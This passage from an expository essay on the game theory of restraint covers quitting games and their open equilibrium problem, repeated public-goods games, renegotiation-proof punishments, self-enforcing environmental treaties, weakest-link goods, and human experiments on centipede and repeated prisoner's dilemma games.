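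All of this assumes that the farms decide at the same time. If they take turns, as in a circle game, the direction of the rotation also matters. Suppose there are five farms and $\delta$ is 0.9 per turn. If the turn passes the same way as the current, each victim moves immediately after the farm that harmed it, and the loss gets back to farm 1 after four turns. Its weight is then $0.9^4$, or about 0.66, which is well above one third, so farm 1 keeps paying. If the turn passes against the current, each victim waits four turns before it can respond, and the loss takes 16 turns to get back to farm 1. Its weight is then $0.9^{16}$, or about 0.19, so farm 1 stops paying.

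The biologist Richard Alexander suggested in 1987 that people might support each other in loops like this, with A helping B, B helping C and C helping A. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed the idea mathematically in *The Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (1989) and found that such loops break easily because help reaches the original giver only after passing through everyone else. They concluded that indirect reciprocity was likely to matter only in small, close-knit groups.

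Boyd and Richerson's conclusion is more pessimistic than the table, partly because they asked a harder question. The table shows when a ring that already works can last. They studied how helping could evolve, which requires that it benefit helpers while they still live among people who don't help. Suppose half of a population follows the farms' rule and the other half never helps anyone. In a pair, a rule-follower has a one in two chance of a partner who will return the help. In a ring of ten, all nine others have to be rule-followers, and the chance of that is one in 512.

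### A circle in which waiting cannot last

The farms have a reason to keep holding back, since they gain from every season of restraint. In *Cyclic Markov Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (1997), János Flesch, Frank Thuijsman and Koos Vrieze analysed a circle of three players who have no such reason. In this quitting game, all three players choose simultaneously at every stage whether to continue or quit, and the game ends as soon as anyone quits. The players receive nothing before the end and do not discount future payoffs. Solan (2000) gives the full payoffs in *The Dynamics of the Nash Equilibrium Correspondence and n-Player Stochastic Games*.

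| Who quits | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 alone | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 alone | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody, ever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A lone quitter gets 1, the next player round the circle gets 3, and the third gets nothing. So each player hopes the player before it will quit and fears that the player after it will.

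The simplest kind of equilibrium would be a stationary one, in which each player quits with the same probability at every stage. This game has none, as one can see by going through the cases:

- If nobody ever quits, everyone gets 0, and any player could get 1 by quitting.
- If only player 1 ever quits, player 3 ends up with 0. It could quit at the first stage and get 1, whether or not player 1 quits at the same moment.
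- If players 1 and 2 both sometimes quit and player 3 never does, player 1 can be sure of 1 by quitting immediately, and by waiting it risks getting 0. So it quits at once. But then player 2 gets 3 by waiting and 0 by quitting, so it never quits, which contradicts the assumption. The other two pairs fail in the same way.

That leaves the case in which all three sometimes quit, with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. None of these can be 1, because if player 1 were certain to quit, player 2 would wait. Each player must therefore be indifferent between quitting and continuing. Player 1 gets 1 by quitting unless player 3 quits too, so quitting is worth $1-p_3$. If player 1 continues, it gets 3 when only player 3 quits, 1 when both of the others quit, and 0 when only player 2 quits. If neither quits, it is back where it started. Indifference requires

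$$1-p_3 = 3p_3(1-p_2) + p_2p_3 + (1-p_2)(1-p_3)(1-p_3),$$

which simplifies to

$$p_2 = p_3\,\frac{2+p_3}{1+p_3^2}.$$

The fraction is greater than 1 for any $p_3$ between 0 and 1, so $p_2$ must be larger than $p_3$. Player 1 is therefore willing to quit only if the player it fears quits more often than the player it is hoping for. The same argument gives $p_3 > p_1$ for player 2 and $p_1 > p_2$ for player 3. No three numbers can satisfy all three inequalities.

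### Taking turns to quit

Although the rules let everyone move at every stage, the players can reach an equilibrium by taking turns. Suppose that only player 1 may quit at the first stage, only player 2 at the second and only player 3 at the third, after which the cycle starts again. Each quits with probability $q$ on its own turn. Player 1 can get 1 by quitting on its turn. If it waits, player 2 may quit and leave it with 0. If player 2 doesn't, player 3 may quit and give it 3. If neither does, player 1 has its turn again, which is worth 1. It is indifferent if

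$$(1-q)\,[\,3q + (1-q)\,] = 1,$$

and the only positive solution is $q = 1/2$.

With these probabilities, player 1 is the one to end the game four times in seven, player 2 twice and player 3 once. The expected payoffs are as follows:

- Player 1 gets $\frac{4}{7}\times 1 + \frac{2}{7}\times 0 + \frac{1}{7}\times 3 = 1$.
- Player 2 gets $\frac{4}{7}\times 3 + \frac{2}{7}\times 1 + \frac{1}{7}\times 0 = 2$.
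- Player 3 gets $\frac{4}{7}\times 0 + \frac{2}{7}\times 3 + \frac{1}{7}\times 1 = 1$.

No player gains by quitting out of turn. If player 2 quits at the first stage, it gets 1 when player 1 continues and 0 when player 1 also quits, an average of 0.5, so it prefers to wait and get 2. Player 3 gets 1 whether it quits or waits, so it gains nothing by quitting. The later stages are the same, with the players' roles shifted round by one.

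All three players are in identical positions on the circle, yet player 2 gets twice as much as the others, only because player 1 goes first. If player 2 went first, player 3 would get the 2. A public draw for the first turn would make the game fair in advance, with an expected payoff of 4/3 each, but once the players knew the result, one would be better off than the other two.

The direction of the cycle also matters. If the turn passed from player 1 to player 3 and then to player 2, player 1 would have a chance of getting 3 before any risk of getting 0. Waiting would be worth $3q + (1-q)^2 = 1 + q + q^2$, which is more than 1 for any positive $q$, so no player would quit on its turn. In *Absorption Paths and Equilibria in Quitting Games*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Krasikov and colleagues (2020) study equilibria in which a player can quit at a random moment during its turn, too suddenly for anyone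 else to quit at the same time. They state that the only such equilibria in this game are the cycle above, started at different points.

In the game as it stands, the three players are better off as a group when somebody quits. A lone quitter leaves them with 4 between them, while waiting forever leaves them with nothing, so quitting is not a failure of restraint. It would be one if the next player got 1.5 instead of 3 and permanent restraint were worth 0.9 to each player. The group would then do best when nobody quits, with a total of 2.7 against 2.5 after a lone quit, but a player who expects the others to wait could get 1 instead of 0.9 by quitting. In one equilibrium of this altered game, each player quits with a probability of about 0.22 at every stage and has an expected payoff of 0.78, less than the 0.9 each would get if nobody quit. Trigger strategies can't prevent this, because the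 game ends when someone quits and the others have no chance to punish the quitter.

Permanent restraint is an equilibrium of a quitting game only if each player gets at least as much from it as from quitting alone. In the altered game, raising the value of permanent restraint from 0.9 to 1.1 would be enough. Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz (2026), in *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration*, give a sufficient condition based on "free-riders". A free-rider prefers the game going on forever to quitting alone, and also prefers any other player quitting alone to doing so itself. If every player is a free-rider in this sense, nobody ever quits. Free-riding usually undermines cooperation, but it supports restraint when the public good consists of not acting, because each player wants to leave the action to someone else.

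### Hiding the moment of quitting

The three-player cycle depends on an exact tie, since player 3 is indifferent between waiting and quitting during player 1's turn. Solan breaks the tie by giving player 3 slightly more than 1 if it quits together with player 1, with matching changes for the other pairs. Player 3 now prefers to quit too, so the cycle is no longer an equilibrium. Solan proves that if the change is small enough, the game has no exact equilibrium. It does have approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than some small amount by deviating. As that amount shrinks, the cycle needs more stages, with no upper limit.

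Longer cycles help because they make it harder to predict when a player will quit. If player 1 spreads its 50 per cent chance of quitting over ten stages, it has only about a 7 per cent chance of quitting at each one. Player 3 can no longer guess the right moment to join in, so it gains almost nothing by trying.

*Quitting Games – An Example* (Solan and Vieille, 2001) presents a four-player game in which spreading the risk in this way doesn't work. Players 1 and 2 are partners, and so are players 3 and 4. A lone quitter gets 1, its partner gets 4, and the other pair gets nothing. Quitting never brings a player more than 1, whoever else quits. In the simplest equilibrium, players 1 and 3 may quit only at odd stages, and players 2 and 4 only at even stages. With the paper's payoffs, each player quits with a probability of about a quarter at each of these stages, so there is a real chance that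 two players will quit at once.

To see why the players can't avoid this, suppose that the chance of quitting were always tiny, so that two players almost never quit together. The payoffs would then add up to 5, so at least one player, say player 1, would expect more than 1 and would wait for its partner, player 2, to quit. Player 1's expected payoff can fall back to 1 only after a period in which player 2 might quit but doesn't. Players 3 and 4 must not quit during that period, because otherwise player 2's own expected payoff would rise with every stage it survived, and it too would stop quitting. But by the end of the period, players 3 and 4 both expect more than 1, so each waits for the other to quit and neither does.

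### What is still unknown

Every two-player quitting game has an approximate equilibrium in stationary strategies. Solan proved in 1999 that every three-player quitting game has an approximate equilibrium too, though it may have to be cyclic. For four or more players, nobody knows whether one always exists. This is surprising because the games are so simple. Each player can only continue or quit, and the game ends as soon as anyone quits.

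There are several partial answers. In a companion paper to their example, Solan and Vieille prove that an approximate equilibrium exists whenever each player would rather quit alone than together with others. *A topological approach to quitting games* (Simon, 2012) shows that, if the answer to a certain question in topology is yes, approximate equilibria also exist in all games where a player who quits alone gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player.

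Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues measure progress through the game by the probability that it has already ended, rather than by the number of stages. For one class of games, they construct an equilibrium in which a player is willing to quit only when their expected payoff has fallen to what they would get by quitting alone. The construction works if, in every subgroup, the chance of quitting can be divided so that no member gets less than they would by quitting alone, and at least one gets exactly that much.

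In a five-player example from the same paper, players 1, 2 and 3 can take turns in a cycle any number of times before players 4 and 5 get a turn. In one equilibrium, the first three even go round infinitely often, with smaller and smaller chances of quitting, before the other two get a turn. A follow-up, *The APS approach for undiscounted quitting games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Krasikov and colleagues, 2026), characterises some of the payoffs that approximate subgame-perfect equilibria can produce.

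In a stochastic game, the players' moves can change the situation they face next, and quitting games are a special case. *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (2025) studies another special case, and describes whether stochastic games in general have equilibria as one of the main open problems in game theory. A web page of *open problems* in the field lists both the general question, suggested by Abraham Neyman, and the question for quitting games, suggested by Solan. Neyman offers a meal in any restaurant in the world for an answer to his question, and will also pay for the journey if the answer is yes. A single quitting game without an equilibrium would answer it in the negative and win the meal. *A Stochastic Game without Approximate Equilibria* (2023) takes the view that such a game exists, but doesn't provide one.

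The problem disappears if all the players see a new random signal at every stage, such as the toss of a public coin. Solan and Solan (2020) proved in *Quitting Games and Linear Complementarity Problems* that every quitting game then has an approximate equilibrium, in which the signals determine whose turn it is to quit and with what probability. Parties to an agreement could arrange such a draw themselves, but it would only make their behaviour predictable, and somebody may well still quit.

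Simon and colleagues show that the players may not need a coin in stopping games, a broader class in which payoffs can change over time and in response to chance events. If those events keep producing new randomness that everyone can observe, the players can use it to coordinate, and an approximate equilibrium exists for any number of players. With three players, one exists even without that randomness. Quitting games with four or more players remain unsolved, because the players have nothing to observe until somebody quits.

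## Repeated contribution: when a group can sustain restraint

The parties to a real agreement, unlike the players of a quitting game, usually keep dealing with each other after a defection and can respond to it. The simplest model of this is the linear public-goods game from the first section, repeated with the same players. In each round, they choose their contributions simultaneously and then see what everyone gave.

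### How patient the players have to be

In the invented four-player game, each player has 10 to give or keep, and each unit given returns 0.4 to every player. Everyone gets 16 if all give and 10 if nobody does. Suppose all four use a trigger strategy, giving everything until someone gives less and nothing from then on. If A keeps its 10, it gets 22 instead of 16 in that round, and 10 instead of 16 in every later round. A gains 6 once, but its future losses are worth $6\delta/(1-\delta)$ now, which is at least 6 if $\delta$ is at least one half. Four players who are that patient can therefore sustain full contribution.

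The same comparison works for any group. A player who keeps its endowment $e$ loses its own share of what it would have given, so it gains $e(1-r/n)$. In each later round it loses the difference between full contribution, which pays $re$, and no contribution, which pays $e$. It keeps giving if

$$e\left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right) \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,e(r-1),$$

and solving for $\delta$ gives

$$\delta \ge \frac{n-r}{r(n-1)}.$$

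A player who keeps only half of its endowment gains half as much and suffers the same punishment, so a threat that deters complete defection deters partial defection too. The punishment is also subgame perfect, because a player does best by giving nothing when nobody else gives. In CORE Econ's irrigation example, a defecting farmer would gain 2 in one season and then lose 22 in every later season, so the threshold is only about 0.08.

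Patient players don't need a permanent punishment. *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (Chen, Zhou and Wang, 2022) discusses a milder plan called all-or-none, in which players give if everyone did the same thing in the previous round and keep otherwise. After a single defection, nobody contributes for one round, and then everybody gives again. Without discounting, this is an equilibrium if $r \ge 2n/(n+1)$. For four players that threshold is 1.6, so the invented game is on the borderline, because a defector gains 6 in one round and loses 6 in the next. With any discounting, one round of punishment is too short in that game, but two rounds are enough if $\delta$ is at least about 0.62.

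Chen and colleagues also let players leave the pool for a round and take a small safe payoff. Players who respond to a defection by leaving for one round and defecting for one round can sustain cooperation with lower multipliers, down to about 1.33 in a group of four. This is less useful for modeling restraint on problems like climate change, because countries cannot temporarily stop sharing the atmosphere.

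### Whether larger groups find it harder

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that only small groups can sustain this kind of cooperation. In the formula, the effect of group size depends on what stays the same as the group grows.

| Players | Lowest δ if the multiplier stays at 1.6 | Lowest δ if the return per unit stays at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
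| 50 | 0.62 | 0.03 |

The middle column applies when the players have to divide the benefit. If ten fleets instead of four share a fishing ground, the fish that one fleet leaves in the sea are split ten ways, and each fleet gets back less of what it gives up. Even so, the threshold never rises above $1/r$, or 0.625, however many fleets there are.

The right-hand column fits a nonrival benefit, as a public good is supposed to be. If ten countries instead of four could test nuclear weapons, one country's restraint would still spare each of the others the same amount of fallout. The temptation to test would be the same, but a country that set off a general return to testing would suffer the fallout from nine others instead of three. Larger groups would therefore find restraint easier to sustain.

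Wolitzky's *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for repeated games in general. If the gain from a single defection stays bounded and cooperation remains clearly better than the alternative, the required discount factor doesn't depend on the number of players. Wolitzky sees no obvious reason why larger groups should do worse if everyone observes everything, but adds that this assumption becomes more extreme as the group grows.

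### The folk theorem

Full contribution is only one of many outcomes that patient players can sustain. The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. James Friedman's 1971 version uses trigger strategies like the one above. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that is better for every player than an equilibrium of the one-round game by threatening to return to that equilibrium.

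Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended the result to every "individually rational" outcome. These are the outcomes in which each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others did their best to hurt it. In the four-player game, the worst the others can do to A is give nothing, and A can then keep its 10, so any feasible outcome that gives everyone more than 10 qualifies. Their theorem has several conditions:

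- The game has no known last round, and the players are patient enough.
- Everyone can see what the others have done.
- There are only two players, or the game has "full dimensionality". This means roughly that the players' payoffs can vary independently, as they can in the linear public-goods game but not in a pure coordination game.

The theorem shows that restraint is possible, but not that it will happen. It is also an equilibrium for nobody ever to give anything, whatever the discount factor. Some very unequal arrangements are equilibria too. Suppose that A, B and C give their 10 in every round and D never gives anything, and that all giving stops if A, B or C defects. The three givers get 12 each and D gets 22. A giver who stops gains 6 once and then loses 2 a round, so the arrangement holds if $\delta$ is at least 0.75. The givers would rather have D contribute, but they still get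 more than the 10 each would get if all giving stopped.

Rasmusen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, concludes that showing some behaviour is an equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game means little, because almost any behaviour is. The players also have to settle on the same equilibrium. Wolitzky cites the name "missing choreographer" problem for this difficulty, and knows of no work on whether it gets worse with group size in repeated games.

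### When the punishers would rather forgive

A more direct objection to the trigger strategy is that the players have reason to call off the punishment. When A keeps its 10, B, C and D lose 4 each. The strategy then requires them to stop giving forever, and each loses 6 a round. At $\delta = 0.9$, those future losses have a present value of 60 for each player when the punishment starts. No single player can avoid the loss by giving alone, but if the four can talk to each other, A will suggest that they forget the matter and start again, and all four would be better off agreeing. If A expects the others to agree, it has no reason not to defect in the first place.

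Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, made this objection precise. They find it inconsistent to assume that players can agree on a good equilibrium at the start but not after a defection. They call an equilibrium "weakly renegotiation-proof" if none of its continuations is worse for every player than another of its continuations. The trigger strategy fails this test because everyone prefers the cooperative phase to the punishment.

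With two players, a different punishment passes. The game is the prisoner's dilemma from the section on rotations, except that the players choose simultaneously. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. If A defects, the plan is for A to hold back in the next round while B defects, and then for both to hold back again. A gains 1 by defecting and loses 3 in the next round, so it is deterred if $\delta$ is at least one third. A accepts the punishment under the same condition, because refusing would gain it 1 and bring the same punishment a round later. B gets 4 instead of 3 during the punishment, so it has no reason to forgive A.

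This is an example of Farrell and Maskin's general result. Patient players can sustain an outcome if each player can be punished in a way that leaves the offender worse off, even if it resists, and the other player at least as well off as before. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found an error in one step of the proof and repaired it by making the conditions slightly more demanding. Farrell and Maskin's analysis covers only two players.

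Scott Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) applies the idea to larger groups. Countries either cooperate or defect, and after a defection the offender has to cooperate while all the others punish it by defecting. In the four-player game, if A had defected, it would then give its 10 while B, C and D kept theirs. Those three would each get 14, less than the 16 they would get by forgiving A, so they forgive. In a group of three with the same return per unit, each punisher would also get 14, but full cooperation would give each player only 12, so they punish.

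More generally, if a unit given returns $\lambda$ to each player, a punisher gets $1+\lambda$ per unit of endowment and would get $\lambda n$ by forgiving. The punishment is therefore credible only if

$$n \le 1 + \frac{1}{\lambda},$$

which is 3.5 when $\lambda = 0.4$. More patience does not help. A group of ten could sustain full contribution with a $\delta$ of only 0.17 if it could rely on the trigger strategy, but it fails this test at every $\delta$, because full cooperation pays 40 each and nobody will give that up to punish one defector.

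The limit can be high if cooperation is worth little. In one of Barrett's examples, a country that cooperates gives up 149 and brings 1 to every country. Full cooperation can be sustained among 150 countries, but each gains only 1 overall. Barrett concludes that self-enforcing agreements can include everyone only when there isn't much to gain.

### Making the defector pay the others

Barrett's limit arises because all the other players punish a defector by defecting together, which destroys most of the benefit they are trying to protect. Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, point to earlier work in which only some of the players carry out the punishment. In the four-player game, suppose B and C respond to A's defection by keeping their endowments for one round while A and D give. B and C then get 18 each,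 more than the 16 from forgiving A, so they won't agree to forgive. A gets 8 instead of 16, which deters it from defecting if $\delta$ is at least 0.75. Four players can therefore exceed the limit of three, but D also drops to 8 despite having done nothing wrong, and A and D would both gain by paying B and C to forgive.

Heitzig and colleagues propose a gentler rule for cases where contributions can take any size. Each player starts with an agreed target. After every round, the players compare what each one gave with what it owed, and set the next round's contributions by the formula

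$$\text{new liability} = \text{target} + \alpha\,(\text{own shortfall} - \text{mean shortfall}).$$

A player who falls short has to give more next time, and the others together give that much less, so the total the group owes never changes.

For example, suppose that the four players' contributions are multiplied by 1.6 up to a total of 24, and that anything beyond this is wasted. Each player's target is 6, which gives each a payoff of 13.6. Let $\delta$ be 0.9 and $\alpha$ be 1.2. If A gives only 2 in the first round, its shortfall is 4 and the mean shortfall is 1, so A owes $6 + 1.2 \times 3 = 9.6$ in the second round and each of the others owes $6 - 1.2 = 4.8$.

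| Round | A gives | B, C and D each give | Total | A's payoff | Payoff of B, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 20 | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 24 | 10.0 | 14.8 |
| 3 onwards | 6 | 6 | 24 | 13.6 | 13.6 |

A gains 2.4 in the first round and loses 3.6 in the second, which is worth 3.24 after discounting, so it should not have defected. The other three do better in the second round than they normally would, so they have no reason to forgive A. Because the total payoff is already at its maximum, no alternative could make all four better off.

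A might also refuse to pay in the second round, but each unit it withholds saves it 0.6 and raises its next liability by 0.9, so it always does better to pay now. The same reasoning applies after any number of missed payments. Heitzig and colleagues show that when all players benefit equally, any $\alpha$ above $1/\delta$ is enough (about 1.11 here), and that groups of players cannot gain by defecting together either. Small mistakes do little harm because the response is proportional to the shortfall and ends once the player has paid.

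Under a similar-looking rule in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a country that missed its target had to make up 1.3 times the shortfall in the next period. But the rule did not reduce the cuts required of other countries. In the model, total cuts would then be larger than any country wants, and the countries would be tempted to agree to lower them. A country that never made up its shortfall would also face no consequence.

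The proof relies on strong assumptions. Everyone can see all contributions, an extra unit costs every player the same (which a market in emissions permits could bring about), and the players have already agreed on the targets. The proof also assumes that contributions have no upper or lower limit. If A had given nothing in the first round, it would owe 11.4 in the second, which is more than its endowment. Heitzig and colleagues acknowledge that when contributions are limited, whether large shortfalls can be deterred depends on the actual costs and benefits and on $\delta$.

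The rule suits agreements that limit an activity much better than agreements that prohibit it. A fleet that has exceeded its quota can catch less next year, but a state that has broken a complete ban on nuclear tests can't make up for it later, because the ban already requires it to carry out none. Similarly, in the original four-player game, everyone already gives everything, so A would have nothing left to repay with.

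### How many parties will sign

So far, every player has been part of the agreement from the start, but countries can also decline to join. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) found in two models that treaties without outside enforcement achieve little when many countries share a resource. One model was a repeated game with renegotiation. In the other, countries first decide whether to sign, and the signatories then act together.

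The 1998 paper includes a simple version of the signing game in which countries keep any treaty they sign. The signatories choose whatever is best for them as a group, and everyone else chooses alone. In the four-player game, two signatories would get 8 each by giving and 10 each by keeping, so they keep. Three signatories get 12 each by giving, so they give. A signatory that withdrew from this group of three would get only 10, because the other two would stop giving, so it stays. The fourth player gets 22 by staying out and would get 16 by joining, so it stays out. The treaty ends up with three signatories and one free-rider, the same unequal arrangement as in the folk theorem example.

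If there are ten players and the return per unit is still 0.4, the treaty again has three signatories. Each signatory gets 12 and each of the seven outsiders gets 22, although all ten would get 40 each if everyone joined.

The obvious remedy is a clause that brings the treaty into effect only if all the parties sign. In the group of four, a player who stayed out would then get 10 instead of 16, so everyone would sign. However, the clause has the same weakness as the trigger strategy. If one player still refuses, the other three do better by dropping the clause and giving anyway, and the player who refuses can foresee this.

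These results assume that countries are identical, that each contributes everything or nothing, and that signatories cannot commit to doing anything other than what is best for the group at the time. They also leave out other ways countries could affect each other, most importantly through trade. In the four-player game, a penalty of more than 6 a round on any player who doesn't give would make giving the best choice, even in a single round.

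The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, uses trade sanctions between parties and non-parties as a penalty of this kind. By the time of Barrett's 1998 paper, nearly every country had joined. But the underlying problem was also unusually easy. Barrett argues that the benefit of a ban was so large compared with its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country had followed. The difficulties were making a ban attractive to poorer countries, where side payments helped, and keeping production from moving to countries outside the treaty, where trade restrictions helped.

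It is therefore uncertain how far the same approach would work where each country prefers to free-ride. A trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it, so they may not want to carry out the threat. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) considers trade restrictions as a way to enforce a climate treaty and warns that powerful restrictions may lack both credibility and legitimacy.

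The economist Bård Harstad has given a different reply, which doesn't rely on outside penalties. He points out in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* that the average environmental treaty has 25 members, far more than the theory allows. In his model, countries choose their emissions and also invest in green technology. Very few countries join if a treaty can set both, as in Barrett's results, but the coalition can be much larger if it can set only emissions. Under some conditions, this coalition can achieve the best possible outcome.

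The reason is that members also decide how long the treaty lasts. If a country everyone expected to join stays out, the others expect it back at the next negotiation, so they sign a short treaty to avoid locking themselves into a weak one. Under a short treaty, countries invest little in green technology, because a country with plenty of it can expect the others to demand larger cuts from it next time. This low investment hurts the country that stayed out along with everyone else. The members are willing to punish it this way because they prefer a short treaty in these circumstances.

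Harstad's model has several equilibria, and not all of them have large coalitions. A coalition's size may also be a poor measure of how much its members give up. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* shows that stable treaties can be larger when countries trade fuel and consumer goods, but cautions against assuming that larger treaties bring deeper cuts in emissions.

### When one defector can ruin everything

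All these difficulties arise because a player who defects loses only a small part of the public good. That is true of an additive good, where contributions add up. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer drew attention to a different kind, the "weakest-link" good. One of his examples is a low-lying island where each citizen maintains the sea wall along their own piece of the coast. The water comes in at the lowest point, so the weakest contribution determines how safe everyone is.

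Threshold goods lie in between, and require contributions to reach a certain total. *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with such a good, in which groups could reach a fixed target by contributing.

The table compares the three types for four players who each have 10 and give all or none of it. In each case, everyone gets 16 if all four give. With the threshold good, everyone also gets 16 if only three give, but nothing if fewer do. With the weakest-link good, no one gets anything unless all four give. The entries show how much a player gains by giving the 10 instead of keeping it.

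| Other players who give | Additive good | Threshold of three | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −10 | −10 |
| 1 | −6 | −10 | −10 |
| 2 | −6 | +6 | −10 |
| 3 | −6 | −10 | +6 |

With a threshold of three, there are equilibria in which exactly three players give, and each of them gives willingly because the good would not be provided otherwise. The fourth player gets 26 while the givers get 16, so the players have to decide who the fourth will be. In a repeated game they could take turns. Each would then get 26 in one round out of four, for an average of 18.5, and they would need no threats, because nobody gains by deviating in any single round.

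With a weakest-link good, the game is a stag hunt, so the players need confidence in each other rather than patience or punishments. If a player thinks that each of the other three will give with probability $p$, giving is worth $16p^3$ and keeping is worth 10, so $p$ has to be at least 85.5 per cent for giving to be worthwhile. In a group of ten, it has to be about 95 per cent. Restraint is therefore harder for larger groups in this case, although no member is more tempted to defect.

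This may make the most dangerous cases the easiest to solve, but only if all the parties believe in the danger. If a single reckless act could destroy everyone, nobody who understood this would want to commit it, and the parties would only have to reassure each other. But suppose that a player expects the other three to hold back, and believes that its own defection would cause the disaster with probability $q$. Holding back is worth 16 to it, and defecting is worth $10 + 16(1-q)$, so it defects if $q$ is below 62.5 per cent. One such sceptic is enough to end restraint, even if the other three are certain of the danger.

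## How people and AI agents play these games

In most of the models so far, players can work out the consequences of each move and know what to expect of each other. Economists have spent decades testing both assumptions by having people play for money. More recently, computer scientists have run the same games with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

### Taking turns for money

In the centipede game, players who reason backwards from the last move end the game on the first move. McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, tested whether students would do this. The four-move version began with pots of 40 cents and 10 cents. The player to move could take the larger pot and leave the smaller one to the other player, or pass, which doubled both pots and gave the other player the same choice. If both players passed every time, the first player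 got $6.40 and the second $1.60.

*Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, describes the seven sessions, with 138 students in total. No two students played each other twice, so nobody could profit from what they had learned about an opponent. Only one student took the money at every opportunity, and nine never took it. EconPort, a teaching website for experimental economics, reports that the first player took the money immediately in 7 per cent of the four-move games, 1 per cent of the six-move games and 15 per cent of the games with higher payoffs. Players became more likely to take the money as the pots grew. Later games in a session also tended to end sooner, because students who had lost out in earlier games took the money earlier.

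McKelvey and Palfrey first explained this by altruism. Suppose a few players pass because they also care about the other player's payoff. A selfish player then has two reasons to pass early on. His opponent may be an altruist who will pass as well, or a selfish player who mistakes him for an altruist and passes in the hope of exploiting him later. This requires very few altruists. McKelvey and Palfrey estimated that about 5 per cent of players were altruists, a figure Cooper and colleagues cite in their own work on altruism in experiments.

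In *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey (1996) tested this explanation by removing the gains from passing. The two pots started equal, and each pass moved a quarter of one pot into the other, so the total stayed the same while the split became more unequal. Even an altruist should stop such a game at once. Yet more than half of the games went past the first move, although they all ended early.

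The researchers then tried a quantal response model, in which people make mistakes, make them less often when they would lose more, and know that others make mistakes too. The model resembles Rosenthal's approach to the centipede game, and it fitted both sets of experiments without assuming that any players were altruists. If the model is right, restraint in a rotation will be least reliable where players gain most by defecting, because few will pass up a large gain by mistake.

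Perhaps people can't reason backwards. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij tried the game with chess players, who are practised at this, and found that 69 per cent of first movers stopped immediately, including all 26 grandmasters. But when Levitt, List and Sadoff recruited 206 chess players at two American tournaments for *Checkmate* (2009), only 3.9 per cent of first movers stopped immediately, and none of the 16 grandmasters did.

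Levitt and colleagues also had the same people play Race to 100, in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, 20, 30 and so on. Finding this strategy requires backward reasoning but no beliefs about the opponent. Nearly 60 per cent of the chess players found it, and none of the players who reasoned perfectly in this game stopped at the first move of the centipede game. They therefore seem to have passed because of what they wanted or what they expected of each other. It's still unclear why the other chess players behaved so differently.

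Even the way players state their choices affects the results. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares six centipede games in which people either decided move by move or named in advance the move at which they would stop. In standard theory this makes no difference, but people stopped later when they named a stopping point in advance. Hu and colleagues attribute this to limited depth of reasoning and some noise in people's choices. In their model, the least sophisticated players choose at random, and the others take this into account. If each player has three moves, someone who decides at random move by move stops at the first of them half the time, while someone who picks at random from four plans (stop at the first, second or third move, or never) stops there only a quarter of the time. The opponent therefore has more reason to pass when players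 choose plans in advance.

### Repetition without doubts about other people

A person who defects in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may distrust the other player or may have misjudged the value of future cooperation. *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026) separated these explanations by having people play against a computer and telling them exactly what it would do. The computer used a trigger strategy, cooperating until the person defected and then defecting in every later round.

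In each round, each player earned 75 if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 120 and the cooperator earned 15. After every round, the game continued with a known probability $\delta$. Always cooperating was worth $75/(1-\delta)$, and defecting at once was worth $120 + 30\delta/(1-\delta)$. These are equal at $\delta = 0.5$, so a player should cooperate in every round when $\delta$ is higher and defect in every round when it is lower.

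Almost nobody made the right choice consistently. Duffy and colleagues tested two groups of students, the second of which played longer games, and one group of online workers. Between 1 and 3 per cent of each group chose correctly every time, and between 3 and 8 per cent did so at least 95 per cent of the time. People did respond to $\delta$, but much more gradually than they should have. In the first student group, the share who cooperated in the first round rose from 10 per cent at $\delta = 0.1$ to 76 per cent at $\delta = 0.7$.

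One common mistake was to return to cooperation after defecting. Between 40 and 54 per cent of players in each group did this at least once, although the computer always defected once a player had defected, so each attempt only lowered their payoff by 15. Another mistake, which became more common with experience, was to cooperate for a while and then defect in the round they guessed would be the last. At $\delta = 0.7$, continued cooperation is worth 250 and defection is worth 190. These values are the same in every round because the chance of the game ending never changes. Players may have believed that a game was more likely to end the longer it had lasted.

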